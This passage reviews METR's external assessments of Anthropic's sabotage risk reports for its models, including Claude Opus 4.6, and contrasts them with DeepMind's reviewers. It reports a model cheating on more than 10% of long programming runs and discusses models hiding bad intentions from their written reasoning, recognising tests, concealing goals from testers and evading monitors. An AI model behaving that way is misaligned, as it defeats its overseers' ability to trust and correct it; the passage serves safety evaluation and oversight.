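METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, agreed with the report's conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR rated each claim separately on the quality of the reasoning, whether Anthropic had given enough information, and whether METR agreed. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion on all nine pathways but had reservations about two of the three general arguments. In particular, it thought a model might learn to conceal bad intentions without writing them down in its reasoning.

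Unlike DeepMind's reviewers, METR could read confidential material and question staff. It gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not taught the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model to do this. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An early draft of METR's review listed six significant problems, and the final version listed three. METR also wanted to interview employees to check Anthropic's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published.

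METR was less comfortable with the evidence on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from its testers. METR suspected that the model could recognise tests, and it knew of bad behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. On one set of long programming tasks, for example, the model cheated in more than 10% of METR's runs.

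Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's ability was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Three had first said this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them, and did not think such a small survey would reliably detect dangerous new abilities.

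METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That record is useful evidence against frequent or obvious misbehaviour, but weak evidence about a model that is waiting for a better opportunity. It also wasn't available when Anthropic was deciding whether to release Opus 4.6.

Comparisons with people played a small part in Anthropic's argument. The survey used an entry-level researcher as the standard of comparison, and an early version of the report said that, without further safeguards, Opus 4.6 would not get more security permissions than a single employee. METR mostly accepted the point about permissions but noted that the model could probably find many more ways around them than any one employee.

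METR recommended that Anthropic test its monitoring by trying to defeat it, and that it monitor nearly all of the work in its coding tool instead of 10%. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about a later model, described such a test, but Anthropic corrected the report three days after publication to clarify that the test had covered only one important component.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's separate argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". But METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. Like DeepMind's reviewers, METR judged whether the argument was good enough separately from whether its conclusion was true.

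### What each approach lets people check

DeepMind's approach makes the logic easier to check. Anyone can read the steps, look for a counterexample to the claim about employees and run the published tests on another model. The reviewers found serious weaknesses without any confidential information. But they could not check how well DeepMind's oversight works in practice, on people or on AI.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic makes facts inside the company easier to check, such as how it trained a model and what its monitors cover. But readers have to trust METR's account of evidence they cannot see. Anthropic also had the right to block publication during the review of the Opus 4.6 report. METR says Anthropic removed only some detail about training from one minor point, and METR wants future agreements to allow only this kind of removal.

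Anthropic's conclusion is harder to test than DeepMind's because it calls the risk "very low" without giving a number or comparator. METR complained that Anthropic never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would be incompatible with its claim that the model had no dangerous goals. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. Readers can't tell from those labels whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold. A statement that the model was as likely as an employee to commit serious sabotage would be more informative, but only if someone had measured how often employees do.
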